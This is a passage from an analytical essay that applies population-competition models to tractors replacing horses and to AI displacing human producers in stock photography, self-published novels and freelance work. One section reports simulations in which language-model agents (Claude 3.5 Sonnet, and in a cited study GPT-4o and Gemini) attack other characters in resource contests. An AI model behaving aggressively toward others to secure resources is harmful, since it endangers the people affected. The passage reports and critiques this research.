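| 1920 | 25.7 | 2.5 | 11 per cent |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 40 per cent |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 65 per cent |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 54.9 | 88 per cent |
| 1960 | under 3 | 86.3 | 97 per cent |

The simplest model of such a change is a substitution curve, which assumes that the ratio of new to old technology grows by the same percentage every year. Tractors supplied 0.12 times as much power as animals in 1920, 0.67 times as much in 1930 and 1.84 times as much in 1940. The constant rate that best fits these points multiplies the ratio by 3.9 every decade, which predicts that tractors would supply 89 per cent of farm power in 1950 and 97 per cent in 1960. The actual shares were 88 and 97 per cent. However, the curve predicts only shares, not total farm power, which more than doubled between 1940 and 1960, or the number of horses left.

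The Lotka–Volterra equations do predict numbers. For horses, they say that

growth per head = r(1 − (H + aA)/K)

where H is the number of horses and mules and A is tractor power. The animals declined by 3.0 per cent a year in the 1920s, 2.8 per cent in the 1930s and 6.2 per cent in the 1940s. These three rates are just enough to fix the three parameters. They give a growth rate r of 15 per cent a year, a carrying capacity K of 21.5 million animals and a coefficient a of 0.48, so one horsepower of tractors took the place of about half a horse.

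If we then supply the actual growth of tractor power after 1950, the equation predicts 3.1 million horses and mules in 1958, compared with Csorba's figure of 3.35 million. Extending the decline of the 1940s at a constant rate gives 4.7 million. The equation's error is smaller than the difference between official counts for 1954, when Csorba gives 4.8 million animals and the agricultural census that Southeast AgNet (2026) cites found about 4.1 million.

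The same method fails for tractors. When fitted to the same three decades, the equation for tractors has coefficients with the wrong sign, as though both horses and existing tractors sped up tractor growth. It predicts that growth in tractor power would accelerate in the 1950s, but growth slowed from 7.9 to 4.5 per cent a year. The equations leave out things that affected the spread of tractors. Farmers bought fewer in the Depression and more around the Second World War, and the machines improved. The first general-purpose tractor able to work among growing row crops appeared in 1924. Rubber-tyred models followed in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new tractors had rubber tyres.

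The fitted coefficient also disagrees with an independent estimate. A farm animal supplied about 0.8 horsepower in 1920, so judging by power alone, one horsepower of tractors should have replaced 1.2 animals, not the fitted 0.48. Farmers evidently used much of the new power for work that horses had not been doing. Gause could check his coefficients for yeast against the alcohol each species produced, but here the two estimates differ by a factor of more than two.

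The long-run forecast is less accurate. With tractor power held at its 1960 level, the equation predicts that the horse population would shrink by about 14 per cent a year, leaving roughly 10,000 animals in 1999. Olmstead and Rhode report that farms then had over 3.2 million, more than in 1960. People kept almost all of them for recreation, a use unrelated to tractors.

### Why horses are a weak guide to people

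Tractors replaced horses without competing for their feed. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that feeding horses and mules, on farms and off, took 93 million acres of cropland at the peak in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. The freed land grew food for people and almost surely lowered crop prices. The number of horses therefore fell while their feed was getting easier to buy, whereas in resource competition models the winner draws the shared resource down until the loser starves. The horses' decline more closely resembles the economic models, in which a worker's pay falls below the cost of upkeep. The adjustment was still slow, and farmers used both kinds of power for decades, partly because the tractor also changed the prices of horses and feed.

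Farmers decided how many horses to breed, sell and kill. Csorba reports that slaughterhouses making animal food took 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, and 49 per cent by 1956. Unlike people, horses could not own land and live on the rent, move to a city or vote when the value of their work fell.

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors on US farms were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million workers a year, equal to more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Over 15 million people left the farm sector between 1945 and 1960, according to Historical Statistics of the United States. Most found other work, and the country's population kept growing. Farmers who stayed pressed the government for support and got it.

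The comparison with horses becomes closer if people lose these advantages. Someone who had no property or political influence, and whom machines could undercut in any job, would depend on others' goodwill, much as a horse does. The comparison depends on whether people will end up in that position, which the census figures for horses cannot show.

Engineers have also applied the Lotka–Volterra equations to competing and cooperating technologies. Zhang, Allaire and colleagues extended the equations in *A case against the trickle-down effect in technology ecosystems* (2019) because the usual curves treat each technology in isolation. Their model tracks each technology's performance, not the number of units, so even an accurate forecast would not show whether one population drives out another.

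### Markets for images and books

Stock photographs provide the cleanest evidence on competition between human and AI producers, because one large platform began accepting AI images in December 2022 but, for copyright reasons, continued to ban them from pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each of 1,841 search terms, such as "tennis ball", as a market, and compared the change in markets open to AI with the change in 395 markets for brands. Their data cover 62,124 artists and about 3.3 million images. The platform charges the same price for every image. It suspends artists who hide their use of AI, so its AI labels are fairly reliable.

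In the open markets, the number of active producers rose by 88 per cent, while the number working without AI fell by 23 per cent. Monthly uploads rose by about 4,900 images in total, although uploads of images made without AI fell by 800. Total sales rose by 39 per cent, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially.

We can use these figures for a rough estimate of a competition coefficient. If uploads rose by 4,900 despite the loss of 800, there were about 5,700 new AI images a month, and each took the place of

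800 / 5,700 ≈ 0.14 human images

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the human side settles where H + aA = K, so a would be 0.14 if K had stayed the same. K probably grew, because AI images attracted new buyers, and this growth would hide part of the displacement, so 0.14 is more likely to be too low than too high.

The coefficient also varied between markets. Production in small niche markets shifted almost completely to AI. AI displaced human artists less in markets for pictures of people, where the seller needs a legal release from the person shown. Goldberg and Lam infer from the rising quality of the remaining human work that weaker artists were leaving. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' contest model, in which creators with the highest costs give up first. By contrast, the model in Zhang and Zhang's (2026) *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* predicts that AI will mainly displace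 work in the middle of the quality range.

For novels, the evidence is more about earnings than the number of producers. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged made up 20 per cent of titles but only 12 per cent of sales in the weeks around publication. Their share of all sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

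Novels with no detected AI text still made up 73 per cent of the best-selling 5 per cent. But between 2023 and 2025, their average revenue in the first 90 days after release fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 per cent in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural and horror books, where AI text appeared last and was least common. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the comparisons associational because genres differ in many other ways.

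They also report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. Both figures exaggerate the growth of the market, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so starts almost empty. The study counts titles and pen names, so it can't show how many human authors have given up. Of the 385 names that kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 released more books a month than before. Unlike horses, some producers therefore moved from one population to the other.

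### Freelance work

Studies of online freelancing disagree about how much human work AI has displaced. *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding fell 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports much smaller effects for freelancers in exposed occupations, with 2 per cent fewer contracts and 5 per cent lower earnings. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of a platform where total contracts and earnings held steady, although established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids for nearly a year. Those in fields such as copywriting and translation were much more likely to move into new kinds of work.

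These results are partly compatible because they measure different things. A client may post fewer jobs while filling more of them, and a platform's total can stay level while work moves from writers to other freelancers.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) compares contracts on the freelance platform Upwork from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in a freelancer's profile became less useful for predicting whom clients hired, and the hourly rate became more useful. We would expect this if a cheap substitute made workers more interchangeable, as in Restrepo's model, but the finding does not show how far wages will fall.

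Company spending has shifted much more than the contract studies suggest. Mediabistro reports a study by Ramp, a business payment card company, which found that the share of company spending on freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. The rise is more than five times the fall, so most of the AI money must have come from elsewhere. Firms can also hire freelancers without a marketplace. Upwork (2026) reports from its own survey that over a third of skilled US knowledge workers now freelance, up from about a quarter a year earlier, though it has a commercial interest in that result.

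Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. The artists reported more stress and fewer job opportunities, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't measure how much of the loss AI caused.

The data from all of these markets cover producers or their sales. An illustrator who leaves a platform has lost income and perhaps a career, but remains part of the human population. Field studies can therefore test the economic models much more directly than the ecological ones.

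### Simulated populations

Researchers can follow every member of a simulated population and repeat the experiment, which they can't do with people. In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) put 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid. The predators learned to hunt by trial and error and starved if they caught no prey. The two populations rose and fell in turn, much as in the predator–prey version of the Lotka–Volterra equations. The million agents in the title refer to a separate experiment, which kept the number of predators fixed at two million and tested when they hunt in groups.

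Yang and colleagues fitted the equations to runs they had already observed, so the match does not test whether the equations can forecast. But they had set the prey's birth rate themselves, so that parameter can be checked. The fitted rate was 0.0067 when the true rate was 0.006, and 0.0086 when it was 0.01. Both estimates were within 15 per cent of the true rate, although the equations leave out the grid, the hunting groups and the learning. When Yang and colleagues raised the prey's birth rate and switched learning off, the predators died out and the prey multiplied unchecked. Parameters measured while a population behaves one way may therefore be unreliable once its members start or stop learning.

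In newer simulations, language models make the choices. For *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, control 16 characters on a small grid. The characters could gather food, trade, attack and move, and those that ran out of food died. Pasichnyk varied how much food each character used per turn. Attacks made up 9.5 to 14.6 per cent of actions, and one to four characters survived to the end. Trade peaked at 29 exchanges when characters used a moderate amount of food, compared with 11 or 12 when they used little.

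In another run, half of the characters could propose to have offspring, and the other half accepted or refused. No character attacked another in 40 turns, and 12 of the 19 characters that existed during the run survived to the end. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression. Easily obtained food alone does not explain the difference, because a survival run in which food was equally easy to obtain had 76 attacks. But the mate-choice run also used a newer version of the program, a smaller grid, fewer turns and a new option to send messages, and Pasichnyk ran it only once.

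Single runs are unreliable here. In two early trials with the same food cost and number of resource sites, the characters made 58 attacks and 37 trades in one and 10 attacks and 4 trades in the other. That gap is larger than the difference between moderate and low food costs, so the peak in trade may be due to chance. Results also depend on the model. Pasichnyk cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4o and Gemini attacked more than 80 per cent of the time when resources were scarce. A planned follow-up would put several models in the same arena.

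These simulations can't show what people would do when short of food or power. Nobody in them is hungry, owns a house, fears prison or has children to protect. The language model was trained on many accounts of survival contests, so its characters' behavior may reflect the stories people tell about scarcity. The experimenter also sets the payoffs. An attack in Pasichnyk's arena uses one token, and in the Hawk–Dove game the share of hawks depends on the penalty set for fighting. Since one model played every character, the simulations also don't test people against machines.

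### Measured and assumed parameters

| Parameter | What researchers have measured | What modellers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of machines on people | Displacement in a few markets, such as the figures behind the estimate of 0.14 human images per AI image; small effects on electricity prices | Any effect on human births, deaths or living standards |
| Effect of people on machines | Almost nothing | Its size, and whether people mostly hinder machines or help them |
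| Carrying capacities | Current use of electricity, chips and land | How many people or machines these resources could support |
| Growth and loss rates of machines | Growth in data-centre electricity use | How fast machines would multiply if their own earnings paid for new ones |
| Payoffs from fighting and yielding | Attack rates among simulated agents | The payoffs to real people, companies and AI systems |
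| Rate of shared failures, cost of helping, accuracy of repair | Nothing | All three, in Lo and Zhao's model |
| AI's independence from people and care for them | Nothing on the scales that Mohseni uses | Both |

The empty entries matter most where the outcome is sensitive to them, as it was when Lo and Zhao varied their assumed ranges.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose filling some of the gaps with experiments that include both people and AI agents. Researchers would vary the proportion of AI agents, how much people know about them, and whether the agents coordinate, then use the results to set the parameters of evolutionary models such as the replicator equation. Earlier work suggests that small proportions can matter. In one experiment, a few bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate in a network. In some mathematical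 models, a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation stable in the whole population.

Each of the three variations could inform a model of people and machines. Changing what people know would show how accurately they reward the agents that helped them, and the spread of helpful machines in Lo and Zhao's model depends on that accuracy. Changing the proportion of AI agents would show whether people fight or yield differently when the rival is a machine, which the Hawk–Dove prediction depends on. Letting the agents coordinate would test the assumption that copies of a model act independently.

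Han and colleagues regard the link between short experiments and long-run change as an open problem. Researchers can observe participants' habits in an hour-long laboratory session, but not effects on whether they have children or can heat their homes. To measure these effects, researchers would have to follow regions with different exposure to automated systems for many years, recording rents, bills, wages and health as well as population.
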